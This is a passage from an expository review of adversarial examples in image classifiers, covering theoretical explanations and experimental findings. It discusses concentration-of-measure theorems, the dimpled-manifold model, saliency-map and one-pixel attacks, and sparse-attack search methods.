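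Shafahi and colleagues adapted the argument to pictures whose values lie between 0 and 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns less than half of all possible pictures. A random member of that class is either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

1 − U e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

Here U is the highest density of the class, relative to pictures spread evenly over the whole space. The exponent includes a later paper's correction to the published theorem. If U is 1 and ε is 2, fewer than one picture in a million escapes. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 2, divided equally, alters each value by only about 0.005. The result holds for any classifier, linear or not.

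A class with U = 1 looks like television static. If each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture stays within one half of its range, U is at least 2 to the power of 3,072. The formula then gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 26, which is equivalent to changing every value by nearly half its full range. Neighbouring pixels in natural pictures also tend to have similar values, which concentrates the classes much further.

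The same paper has a theorem that if an attacker may change up to k of an image's n pixels, a successful attack exists with probability at least 1 − 2U e^(−k²/n). Even for static, a 99 per cent guarantee in a greyscale picture of 224 by 224 pixels requires allowing 516 changed pixels, about 1 per cent of the total. For a single pixel the formula gives a negative number, so concentration of measure provides no reason to expect one-pixel attacks to work.

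To separate the effect of dimension from that of the data, Shafahi and colleagues compared two image sets of similar dimension. CIFAR-10 photographs have 3,072 input values each, and MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136. The photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute this at least partly to photographs being more varied and less concentrated than digits, though the two sets also differ in other ways.

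Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, varied the size of real pictures without padding them with copies. They used high-resolution photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, photographs of 30 kinds of food, and pictures made by ten image generators, where the task was to name the generator. They shrank the pictures in each collection to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. For each collection and size, they trained four architectures in four ways, making 192 networks in all: normally, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input, and with denoising of the input. For each network, they measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90 per cent of the pictures it had labelled correctly.

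Larger pictures needed smaller changes to fool the networks. Between 64 and 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed to fool the most robust network fell by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for the generators. The square root of this measure, which is the typical change per value, fell by factors of about 2.4 and 4.8. If margins stayed the same, square-root growth of the gradient would suggest a factor of 400/64, or 6.25. For the normally trained networks on these two tasks, the factors range from about 2.6 to 11.5, so the square-root rule correctly predicts the direction of the effect but does not reliably predict its size.

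The concentration theorems cannot explain these results. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume that each class occupies by drawing a box around its pictures, aligned with the directions in which they vary most. They write this volume as e^(−λn), so a larger λ means a more concentrated class. For vegetable seeds the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96. With values like these, the theorem guarantees nothing for changes as small as the ones that succeeded. (The estimates are rough, since they needed tens of thousands of pictures per class and most of those were flipped, cropped or filtered versions of a few hundred originals.)

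The study does not determine whether the trend comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry combined with the distribution of pictures, or from the design of the networks. Its larger pictures also contain finer detail than the smaller ones, so the amount of information changed along with the number of inputs.

### Linear classifiers that resist attack

Tanay and Griffin objected, more basically, that a linear classifier with thousands of inputs need not have adversarial examples. They built pictures of 100 by 100 pixels whose left half was random noise and whose right half was entirely black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 pictures of each class separated them perfectly. It gave the left half weights near zero and the right half nearly equal weights. Following the classifier's gradient from a picture with a black right half turns that half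 grey at the boundary and then white, so the attack produces a real member of the other class.

With 5,000 equal weights of size m, a budget of 8/255 shifts the score by about 157m. The margin is 2,500m, because every pixel on the right has to move halfway from black to white before the label changes. The small effects add up just as in the linear account, but their total is only about a sixteenth of what the attacker needs.

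The objection shows that linear behaviour in high dimensions is not sufficient for adversarial examples. It leaves intact the rule for adding up pixel effects and the explanation of why chosen changes do so much more than noise. But the linear account does not explain why image networks should have gradients that are large compared with their margins.

Tanay and Griffin suggest that small changes can fool a classifier because the boundary between its classes lies close to the data. Pictures vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others, called off-manifold directions. A classifier can put a large weight on an off-manifold direction, which tilts the boundary towards the data but has almost no effect on the classifier's ordinary answers. In one of their calculations, the pictures vary a thousand times less in one direction than in the other. Increasing this tilt from 9 to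 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2 per cent of the pictures.

Stronger regularisation has been found to reduce the tilt of the decision boundary in linear classifiers. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training does the same in deep networks.

Like the always-black corners, a tilted boundary makes a classifier sensitive to an input it does not rely on. Suppose a classifier has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and chooses the label by the sign of the score x₁ + 100x₂. In ordinary pictures, x₁ is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, while x₂ stays within about 0.001 of zero. The x₂ term then contributes at most about 0.1 to the score, which never changes a label, so replacing x₂ with zero would not reduce accuracy. But an attacker can change the label by moving x₂ by only 0.012, which shifts the score by 1.2, whereas changing it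 through x₁ would take a change of about 1.

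## Proofs about where the sensitivity comes from

The classifier with the score x₁ + 100x₂ is sensitive to an input it does not rely on, but its weights were chosen by hand. Real networks start with random weights, which training adjusts. Theorists have proved results about networks both before and after training. If a network can be sensitive before training, sensitivity alone is no evidence that it has learned details people overlook.

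### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has not learned to recognise anything. In a two-class task, the sign of its output determines the label, so an adversarial example for a given input is a nearby input whose output has the opposite sign.

The simplest case is a classifier with a single layer, which multiplies each value in a picture by a random weight and adds the products. If the picture has 150,528 values of size about 1, and the weights have size about 1/√150,528, or 1/388, most of the products cancel and the output typically has size about 1. The gradient is the list of weights, and its length is also about 1. A step of length 1 against the gradient therefore lowers the output by about 1, which is roughly enough to make a positive output negative. The picture has a length of about 388, so the step changes each value by only about a quarter of one per cent.

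Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that this carries over to deep, fully connected ReLU networks with a fixed number of layers, each much narrower than the one before. For most choices of random weights, following the gradient from an input x for a distance of about ‖x‖/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output. Here ‖x‖ is the length of the input and d is the number of input values.

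The proof scales the input to length √d, so the output is at most about √(log d). A short move switches off only a few of the units that were clearly on, and a random layer that narrows its input still passes on a fixed fraction of the signal even when many of its inputs are off. The gradient therefore stays above a fixed size along the whole path, and moving somewhat farther than √(log d) takes the output past zero.

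In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) allowed the hidden layer to be wider than the input, though not exponentially wide. They showed that the gradient hardly changes over distances much smaller than the input's norm, so a single step of constant length is enough to find an adversarial example. They present this as theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account.

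Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths. The change is again about 1/√d of the input's length, multiplied by a constant that grows exponentially with depth. They also proved that if the number of layers grows as a power of d, a random network can return nearly the same output for every input, so it has no adversarial examples.

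These theorems describe what happens as networks become very large, and their conditions can be impractical. The proof by Bartlett and colleagues assumes that the narrowest layer has at least (Cℓ log D)^(240ℓ) units, where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, D is the largest width and C is an unspecified constant. With one hidden layer, D = 1,000 and C = 1, that is more than 10²⁰⁰ units. The exponent is probably a by-product of the proof, since Bubeck and colleagues found the same effect in experiments on random multi-layer networks.

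Image classifiers are often convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position, so it has far fewer independent weights than a fully connected layer, and the earlier proofs do not cover it. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) covers some of these networks, namely random ReLU networks of any fixed depth and any width. The proof relies mainly on concentration of measure on the set of all rotations of a d-dimensional space. As on the high-dimensional sphere, if half of the rotations give a positive output, nearly every other rotation is close to one of them, and a small rotation moves the input only slightly. This kind of argument shows that an adversarial example exists but does not show how to find it.

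In February 2026, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* gave a method that needs a smaller change. It proves that one gradient step of constant length flips the sign of the network's output with probability at least 0.95. For typical inputs, that length is again about ‖x‖/√d. The theorem requires a fixed depth, widths that do not grow too much from layer to layer, and a smooth activation function, so it covers smooth versions of the ReLU but not the ReLU itself.

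A simplified form of its proof needs only three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The output at the original picture is at most a.
- The gradient there has a length of at least C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient's length therefore stays at least 2C/3 throughout that region. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output's sign flips. Proving the third fact takes most of the work. The paper splits the signal into frequencies, which a convolution handles separately, and bounds how much a layer can stretch each one.

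All of these networks are sensitive even though they have no correct predictions that could depend on a feature, so a network does not have to learn a feature before it becomes sensitive to it. The theorems also hold for any fixed input, whereas the concentration results of Shafahi and colleagues apply to every classifier but only if the pictures are spread out enough. Daniely and Schacham consider this an advantage because people classify pictures without being fooled, so the interesting cases are those where some robust classifier exists.

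But training changes the weights, so a property of random networks may not hold for trained ones. Daniely and Schacham tested networks with 2 to 8 layers, trained to distinguish even MNIST digits from odd ones. With each image scaled to a vector of length 28, they found adversarial examples a few units away for most of the images. This result is consistent with the theory, but also with many other explanations. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay close enough to linear for the same argument to apply.

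### Directions that training leaves alone

Some of the initial randomness can survive training. It survived in the weights on the always-black corners and in the differences between the weights on copied pixels. The theorems of Melamed and colleagues cover many other cases.

Melamed and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks with m hidden units, trained on data that never varies in ℓ of its d directions. They trained only the first layer and kept the second fixed. At an input where k hidden units are active, the part of the gradient that lies in the unused directions almost certainly has a length of at least

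√(kℓ / 2md).

If half the units are active and half the directions are unused, this is about 0.35, however large the input is. The length of a typical input grows as √d, while training effectively stops once the smallest margin reaches about log² d. For large enough inputs, a change in the unused directions that is small relative to the input should therefore be enough to flip the label.

A large gradient at one point does not guarantee this, because units can switch on or off along the way. A second theorem avoids the problem by using a direction that raises the input to every unit whose output counts toward the wrong class, without raising the input to any unit whose output counts toward the right one. The direction is the same for every picture. The theorem requires a strict condition on size, ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which limits a network for CIFAR-10 pictures to about eight hidden units.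 Melamed and colleagues describe the condition as a technical limitation of the proof.

They also tested the mechanism by training three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to 32 dimensions and varying the size of the initial weights in the first layer. Smaller initial weights made attacks in the unused directions harder but had almost no effect on attacks within the 32 dimensions. The initial weights that remained in the unused directions were therefore a cause of the sensitivity in these networks.

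Ordinary pictures do not have such cleanly unused directions. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions contain 95 per cent of the variation, and in MNIST 153 of 784 do. The remaining directions still contain 5 per cent, so training adjusts their weights, and this small variation may help to predict the label. The theorem assumes no variation in those directions, so it cannot be used to determine whether a trained image network has leftover weights or useful detail there. Leftover weights also cannot explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, as Szegedy and colleagues found.

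### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose a broader explanation, that training itself creates the sensitivity. Natural images lie on or near a surface, the image manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pictures. The manifold is like a flat sheet of paper in a room, with cat pictures and guacamole pictures scattered over it. According to Shamir and colleagues, the classifier's boundary ends up almost flat against the sheet, with shallow dimples that pass below the cats and above the guacamole, even though vertical walls could also separate the two groups.

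They expect this because it makes training easier. The boundary first moves close to the sheet in a "clinging" phase, then bends around the individual examples in a slower "dimpling" phase. A steep slope perpendicular to the sheet lets the dimples stay shallow. But it also means that a tiny step off the sheet changes the label. Such a step looks like noise because it does not lead towards real pictures of guacamole.

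The researchers observed both phases in small synthetic examples with two or three input dimensions. They also measured the average distance from test pictures to the boundary for a ResNet-50 network trained on CIFAR-10. This distance was already small at the start of training, as the theorems on random networks would suggest. It fell quickly over the first few epochs (passes through the training data) and then fluctuated.

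They also compared attacks on and off the manifold. They estimated the manifold's direction near a picture with an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into a short code and rebuilds them. Attacks restricted to off-manifold directions needed only 1 to 3 per cent more distance than unrestricted attacks, while on-manifold attacks needed several times as much. The on-manifold changes were also easier to interpret. In one attack that changed a CIFAR-10 picture's classification from plane to ship, the on-manifold part turned the grass blue.

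These distances are less persuasive than they look, because nearly all directions are off-manifold. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder had a code of 128 numbers for 3,072 input values, so even a random change would lie almost entirely off the manifold. Shamir and colleagues report the figures needed for a comparison:

| Data | Random change: total length ÷ on-manifold length | Adversarial change: total length ÷ on-manifold length | Distance needed on the manifold ÷ distance needed without restriction |
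|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 7.0 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| ImageNet | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Adversarial changes were further off the manifold than chance would predict on CIFAR-10, but closer to it on MNIST and ImageNet. The last two columns are also nearly equal, as a linear approximation predicts if the unrestricted attack follows the gradient. Under that approximation, an attacker restricted to part of the gradient has to move further by a factor of the whole gradient's length divided by that part's length.

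The measurements show that off-manifold changes are usually enough to fool these networks, but they give little support to the stronger claim that training makes the networks' outputs especially steep in those directions. The estimates of the manifold are also rough, since the autoencoders for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet were trained on only two classes each.

Shamir and colleagues consider their account compatible with the one based on non-robust features, which they associate with the off-manifold directions. They say the main problem their model leaves open is the transfer of adversarial examples between different networks.

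### When training misses a robust network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, constructed cases where a robust two-layer network exists and proved that training still produces a fragile one. For some other tasks there may be no robust network, in which case training could hardly be at fault.

One of their examples can be described as a set of simple pictures, each with 10,000 pixels. One pixel has brightness 100 and the rest have brightness 0. If the bright pixel is among the first 5,000 pixels, the picture belongs to class A, and otherwise to class B. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per pixel, label every picture correctly. Units for the first 5,000 pixels add to the score and the other units subtract from it, so a positive score means class A.

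In the robust network, each unit computes max(0, brightness/50 − 1), so it outputs 0 unless its pixel is brighter than 50. In the fragile network, each unit computes max(0, brightness/100), so it responds to any brightness above 0. Both networks give every A picture a score of 1.

Raising all 5,000 pixels in the second half of an A picture by 0.04 lowers the fragile network's score by 0.0004 per pixel, or 2 in total. The score falls from 1 to −1, and the label changes. The L2 length of this change is 2.8, compared with 100 for the picture. The same change has no effect on the robust network, and no change shorter than 50 can make that network mislabel a picture.

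Training favours the fragile solution because its weights are smaller. Other researchers had already shown that with the usual loss functions, if training continues indefinitely in very small steps and fits all the examples, the weights approach the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. (Strictly, they approach a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for this minimum.) In a linear classifier without an offset, the smallest weights also put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. But in the two-layer network, the robust solution needs weights twice as large and a threshold for every unit, so keeping the weights small works against robustness.

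The general theorem covers training sets whose examples are nearly at right angles to one another. It shows that adding up the examples of one class and subtracting those of the other gives a single change that fools the network on every training example, once it is scaled and given the right sign. If neither class is very rare, the length of this change is at most about √(d/m) for m examples. The change depends only on the training set, not on the network's width or random start, so it also fools other two-layer networks trained on the same data.

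The theorem's main restriction is on the number of training examples. With 3,072 input values, it allows at most 1,024 examples if they are exactly at right angles to one another, and only about eight if they point in random directions. An extension allows larger training sets if few enough examples have exactly the smallest margin. The guarantee covers only the training examples, not new ones.

Experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond the cases the proof covers. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on up to d^1.5 random points in d dimensions, with d as high as 1,000. At least 92 per cent of the points ended up at or near the smallest margin, and one small change flipped the labels of all of those. Networks with 100 to 8,000 hidden units were about equally fragile. But to get close to the theoretical limit, they trained the networks until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, much lower than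 engineers normally go.

The labels in these experiments were assigned by coin flip, so the inputs contained no pattern, even an overlooked one, that could predict the label of a new point. The networks became fragile by memorising their examples. Unlike in the case of the black corners, the fragile network in the example with 10,000 pixels uses every pixel that the attacker changes, because each one identifies a training picture of the other class. It is fragile because it responds to small changes in 5,000 such pixels at once.

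### Counting the coordinates an attacker must change

The results so far limit the length of a change but let it affect every pixel. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019), which inspired Daniely and Schacham, instead counts how many input values have to change. It argues that adversarial examples with few changed values are a natural result of dividing a high-dimensional space among a limited number of classes. To move an input into a chosen class, an attacker should need to change roughly as many values as there are classes.

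To make a linear classifier with ten classes choose a particular class, an attacker needs to control the nine differences between that class's score and the others. Changing nine input values gives nine linear equations in nine unknowns, which normally have a solution whatever differences the attacker wants. For ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the attacker would need to change about 1,000 of the 150,528 input values, or 0.7 per cent. A deep ReLU network is linear only within each region of input space, so the attacker has to move from one region to the next. The argument does not depend on learned features, because almost any set of weights gives equations with a solution.

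But the solution may require impossible pixel values. Daniely and Schacham point out that the theorem puts no limit on how far each value moves, and give a simple linear example. Suppose all inputs lie between −1 and 1, no weight is larger than 1/√d, and the score is 1. With d = 3,072 inputs, the largest possible weight is about 0.018. An attacker who changes ten values must move them by an average of at least 5.5 each to bring the score to zero, but the permitted range is only 2. To keep the picture valid, the attacker must change at least 28 values, which means at least ten colour pixels.

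## Attack experiments that change only a few pixels

Attacks with an L0 budget, which limits only the number of changed pixels, directly test whether classifiers are sensitive to individual pixels. Attackers have changed the labels that trained networks assign by altering a single pixel, but this did not work on most images, and the change to the pixel was large.

### An attack built on a saliency map

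In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) adapted the saliency map to choose which pixels to attack. Simonyan's map shows how strongly each pixel affects the score of one class. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, called the target, also needs to know how each pixel affects the other classes' scores, since a pixel that raises the target's score may raise the correct class's score even more.

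Papernot and colleagues therefore computed the derivative of every class output with respect to every pixel. Their adversarial saliency map for target class t gives pixel i the score

S(i) = 0, if ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ < 0 or Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ > 0,

S(i) = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ × |Σ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|, otherwise,

where Fⱼ is the network's output for class j and the sums run over all classes except t. A pixel scores highly only if brightening it raises the target and lowers the other classes taken together. Reversing the conditions gives a map of pixels to darken.

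The outputs in this formula are the ten class values that the network computes just before the softmax. Using probabilities instead would make the map much less informative. Probabilities add up to 1, so any increase in the target's probability equals the total decrease in the others, and the score would reduce to the square of the target's own derivative.

Very few pixels meet both conditions alone, so the algorithm searches over pairs. In the paper's example, one pixel raises the target at a rate of 5 but also raises the other classes at a rate of 0.1, while another lowers the other classes at a rate of 6 but also lowers the target at a rate of 0.5. Each scores zero alone, but together they raise the target at a rate of 4.5 and lower the others at a rate of 5.9, for a score of about 26.6. The algorithm turns the best pair white, recomputes the derivatives and repeats until the network gives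 the target label or 112 of the digit's 784 pixels have changed.

Papernot and colleagues tested an attack that brightens a few pixels in an image to make a classifier assign a chosen wrong label. They used it against LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 30,000 MNIST digits, trying all nine wrong labels for each digit, for a total of 270,000 attacks. Of these, 97.1 per cent succeeded, changing an average of 4.02 per cent of the pixels, or about 32. In a smaller test, darkening pixels instead worked 64.7 per cent of the time.

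These attacks change few pixels, but they change each one a lot. Turning 32 black pixels white produces a change with an L2 length of about 5.7, more than three times what Szegedy and colleagues needed on their digit networks. Papernot and colleagues argue that people cannot perceive the changes, but they tested whether people could read the digits, not whether people noticed the alterations. Online participants read 95 per cent of unaltered digits correctly, and about 90 per cent of digits with up to a seventh of their pixels altered. The altered digits always had larger differences between neighbouring pixels than the originals, so a simple calculation could tell the two apart.

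The researchers also ran the algorithm on an entirely black picture, once with each digit as the target. For 0, 2, 3 and 5, the white pixels it added formed a recognisable digit. So this map partly selects the pixels a person would use to draw the target. Baehrens and colleagues' explanation vectors similarly added the missing strokes of an eight. This is evidence against the idea that attacks work through details people overlook, at least for handwritten digits.

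### The one-pixel attack

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) limited the attack to one pixel in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had already changed classifiers' predictions by altering single pixels, but only as a step towards an attack on about 30 pixels, and they had not measured how often one pixel was enough.

Five numbers describe a one-pixel change to a colour picture: two for the position and three for the new colour. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels and each can take about 16.8 million colours, so there are roughly 17 billion possible changes. Su and colleagues searched them by differential evolution, which keeps a pool of candidate changes, combines them to make new ones, and replaces an old candidate when a new one brings the network closer to the desired mistake. The method uses the network's output probabilities but not its gradients.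 On the three CIFAR-10 networks, an attack took between 12,400 and 20,000 evaluations on average, or roughly one for every million possible changes.

The networks were an all-convolutional network (AllConv), Network in Network and VGG16. The table gives the percentage of pictures whose label changed to any other class.

| Network | Kaggle pictures, evolutionary search | Kaggle pictures, random search | Original CIFAR-10 pictures, evolutionary search |
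|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.7 | 49.7 | 22.6 |
| Network in Network | 72.9 | 41.7 | 35.2 |
| VGG16 | 63.5 | 15.6 | 31.4 |

Su and colleagues also attacked AlexNet with 150 ImageNet photographs at 227 by 227 pixels. Altering one pixel changed the label of 24 photographs (16 per cent), and the network's average confidence in the wrong label was 23 per cent. This confidence was low partly because the search only tried to reduce the probability of the correct class, rather than raise that of a particular wrong class.

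### What the success rates measure

The best-known figures, 64 to 73 per cent, come from a version of the CIFAR-10 test set on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. It contains 300,000 pictures, many of them rotated, clipped, blurred or speckled with bad pixels by an unpublished procedure. Su and colleagues chose it because real pictures also contain unknown noise. But a network is likely to be less confident about a degraded picture, so the attacker has a smaller margin to overcome.

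The test pictures also included some that the network had misclassified, and for these the network's answer was used as the true label. An attack therefore counted as successful if it changed one wrong answer into another, or even into the right one.

This can't account for most of the gap, though. AllConv labels 86.9 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. If that accuracy held on the Kaggle pictures, and the attack changed the label of every misclassified one, it would still have succeeded on 64 per cent of the rest. On the original pictures, where the researchers attacked only correctly labelled ones, it succeeded on 22.6 per cent. The lower quality of the Kaggle pictures probably explains much of the difference, but Su and colleagues also altered two of the networks slightly and used a smaller search, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

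Random search complicates the picture further. Changing a random pixel to a random colour, over and over, eventually flipped half of the Kaggle pictures on AllConv. Su and colleagues infer that vulnerable pixels are common. It could equally be that many of these pictures had almost no margin to begin with, and there is no random search on the original pictures to help decide. (The paper is also unclear about how many random tries each picture got. It mentions 100 in one sentence and an equal number of evaluations for both methods in another.)

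The models were also weak, with AlexNet labelling only 57 per cent of photographs correctly in this set-up. The most reliable result is for the original CIFAR-10 pictures, where an attacker could change between a quarter and a third of correct labels on three older networks by altering one pixel. These are minimum rates, because a longer search might have found more successful attacks.

Producing a particular wrong label was much harder. On the original pictures, changing a single pixel produced the chosen label in only 4 to 6 per cent of attempts. This is consistent with the counting argument that reaching any given one of ten classes should take about ten input values. Success also depended on the classes involved. Changing one pixel could often change the label from cat to dog but hardly ever from cat to car, so many of the pictures probably lay close to a boundary between similar classes.

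### How large a one-pixel change is

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples as the sum of many tiny effects. Su and colleagues suggest that this accumulation "might not be necessary" to explain why images are sensitive to small perturbations, since changing one pixel can be enough to change the classification. Their argument works only if a large change to one pixel counts as a small perturbation.

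A one-pixel change is the smallest possible by the L0 measure but fairly large by the L2 measure. The average attack on AllConv changed each colour channel of its pixel by 123 of the 255 available levels, or 0.48 of the full range. That gives an average L2 length of at least 0.48 × √3, or about 0.83, since the length is shortest when all three channels change equally. Attacks on the other networks made larger changes, up to 158 levels on AlexNet. Researchers who test CIFAR-10 classifiers under an L2 limit usually set it at 0.5, which the typical one-pixel attack would exceed.

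A change of length 0.83 spread evenly over all 3,072 values of the picture alters each value by less than four levels out of 255. In the earlier example of a linear classifier whose weights all have size 0.01, this change shifts the score by about 0.46 when the attacker chooses the sign of each value's change. The single-pixel change shifts it by 0.014, 1/32 as much.

The one-pixel attack doesn't contradict the linear account, because that account is about small changes to every pixel value. But if the attack succeeds on a picture, the classifier can't have a comfortable margin, spread its sensitivity evenly and respond linearly to large changes all at once on that picture. We can't tell from the success rate which of these conditions fails.

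Attacks that change only one pixel succeed far less often than attacks that change more. In a table of results for Network in Network, Su and colleagues list success rates of 35 per cent for one pixel, 98 per cent for Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's attack on about 33 pixels, and 94 per cent for the fast gradient sign method on all 1,024. The last two rates are hard to compare with each other because the table does not give the size of the change per pixel.

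### Moving the pixel

If a network has a weak spot at one exact pixel, the same change should fail at an adjacent pixel. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, counting only attacks on correctly labelled ones. The original attack succeeded on 59 per cent of the pictures with LeNet and 33 per cent with a ResNet, a much deeper network. For every success, they moved the same change to one of the eight adjacent pixels, and then to a pixel chosen at random from the whole picture.

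The same change applied to an adjacent pixel still fooled LeNet in 33.1 per cent of cases and the ResNet in 31.3 per cent. Applied to a random pixel, it fooled them in 4.9 and 3.1 per cent. This suggests that the weak spot is usually a small area, and that the pixel's colour alone is not enough to fool the network.

Vargas and Su attribute this to convolution, in which neighbouring filter positions overlap. With a 3 by 3 filter, nine positions cover each pixel away from the edges. Six of these also cover the pixel beside it, and four cover a diagonal neighbour. Moving the altered pixel by one step therefore still affects many of the same units, although through different weights. They conclude that the vulnerable parts of a network are receptive fields, the patches of the image to which its units respond, rather than individual pixels or units.

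The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Two thirds of the moves to an adjacent pixel failed, so the exact position still matters a good deal. Both networks were convolutional. Testing another kind of network would have shown whether the effect depends on the filters. Neighbouring pixels also tend to belong to the same part of the same object, which might produce some of this pattern in any classifier.

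In the same study, Vargas and Su traced the change through the ResNet. At each layer, they subtracted the network's activity on the altered picture from its activity on the original and mapped the difference. The effect of one pixel started as a point and spread in deeper layers. In one successful attack, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last map.

This spreading alone does not explain the wrong label. Of 1,000 attacks, 318 succeeded and 682 failed, and the average difference at each layer was nearly the same in both groups. The main distinction was that failed changes tended to be farther from the centre of the picture. Some failed changes died out before the last layer. One spread as strongly as a successful change and cut the network's confidence from 99 to 52 per cent without changing the label. Another spread in a similar way but lowered confidence by one percentage point.

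The margin helps explain why the amount of spreading is a poor predictor of whether the label changes. A large internal change leaves the label the same if it raises the scores of the correct class and its closest rival equally, while a smaller change that favours the rival can flip the label. Vargas and Su also propose, without testing it, that altering a pixel fools the network when it disturbs the network's saliency map.

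### Stronger searches and the limits of the gradient

Later work usually lets the attack change a fixed number of pixels to any colour, and reports robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. A weak attack makes this figure too high. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares several attacks on the same CIFAR-10 models and reports that two well-known methods left between 1.8 and 5.8 times as many pictures correctly labelled as the strongest existing combination of attacks did.

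That combination contains a random search, Sparse-RS, and a gradient-based one, Sparse-PGD. Sparse-RS swaps some of the changed pixels for randomly chosen ones, gives each new pixel an extreme colour, and keeps the swap only if it brings the network closer to an error. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to choose both the pixels and their colours, and accepts every step.

Sparse-PGD was the stronger attack on XCiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. By changing 50 of a picture's 50,176 pixels (0.1 per cent), it reduced accuracy to 30.5 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for Sparse-RS. But Sparse-RS was stronger on CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist sparse attacks, which still classified 75 to 84 per cent of pictures correctly under Sparse-PGD and 35 to 61 per cent under Sparse-RS. Those networks had been trained against Sparse-PGD itself, so its failure there reflects the limits of the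 attack more than the safety of the networks.

A random search can work without the gradient by keeping the changes that help. Suppose 50 of a picture's 1,024 pixels are useful to an attacker, who may change 20 pixels and needs at least ten of them to be useful. Choosing 20 new pixels at random on each try succeeds about once in 70 million tries. Swapping one pixel at a time and keeping each swap that helps takes about 300 steps on average.

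The poor showing of the gradient follows from the size of the changes. If an attacker moves one pixel by v, a list of three colour changes, the margin changes by

g · v + error, with |error| ≤ λ‖v‖²/2,

where g is the gradient at that pixel and λ limits how quickly the gradient can change as the pixel's colour does. Moving all three channels across their full range makes ‖v‖² equal to 3, so the error can be as large as 1.5λ. Moving them by 8/255 instead makes the first term about 32 times smaller, but it makes the limit on the error about 1,000 times smaller. An estimate that is accurate for a small change may therefore be useless for a full one.

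*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compares the predicted and true effects of changing one more pixel in images that an attack has already partly altered. On nine CIFAR-10 models from a public robustness benchmark, the correlation between the two was 0.10 to 0.28. On five ImageNet models it was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the size of the predicted effect was almost useless to the attacker. For two of the ImageNet models, changing the 0.1 per cent of pixels predicted to lower the margin most raised it on average.

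This seriously limits saliency maps. The input gradient correctly measures sensitivity to a tiny change, but it is a poor guide to which single pixels can disrupt the classification when an attacker changes them by a large amount. The measurements were taken midway through an attack, so the gradient may be a better guide on an unaltered image. Papernot's attack could still succeed because it changed dozens of pixels, recomputed the derivatives after changing each pair, and worked on images of simple digits.

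The gradient also had some value in the later tests. Its sign indicates whether to raise or lower each colour channel, and following it gave the best of the eight extreme colours in 26 to 36 per cent of cases on the nine CIFAR-10 models, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. The paper's attack uses the gradient to select candidate pixels and colours but keeps a change only if the true loss improves. It equalled or beat the best single attack in the older combination on 17 of 18 test settings.

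The effects of separate pixels were also close to additive. Replacing one changed pixel with another had nearly the same effect as the sum of removing the first and adding the second, with a correlation of at least 0.95. So even full-size changes accumulate somewhat as Goodfellow and colleagues described, but the straight-line estimate of each pixel's contribution fails.

### Ruling out every few-pixel change

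A failed attack doesn't show that a picture is safe, since a better search might succeed. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. Certified defences provide a lower limit by proving that no change to a given number of pixels can alter the label.

Brute force can determine whether changing one pixel in a greyscale digit changes the network's classification. The image has 784 pixels, each with 255 other possible shades, so the test requires running the network on 199,920 altered images. A ReLU network allows a shortcut. As one pixel goes from black to white, the margin (the correct class's score minus the highest other score) is piecewise linear, so its minimum is at an endpoint or where two linear pieces meet. Checking those points for each pixel covers every shade, including shades that an image file cannot store.

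Checking every possible change soon becomes impossible. A small colour picture has 17 billion possible one-pixel changes. A greyscale image of a digit has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, not counting the shades each pixel could take.

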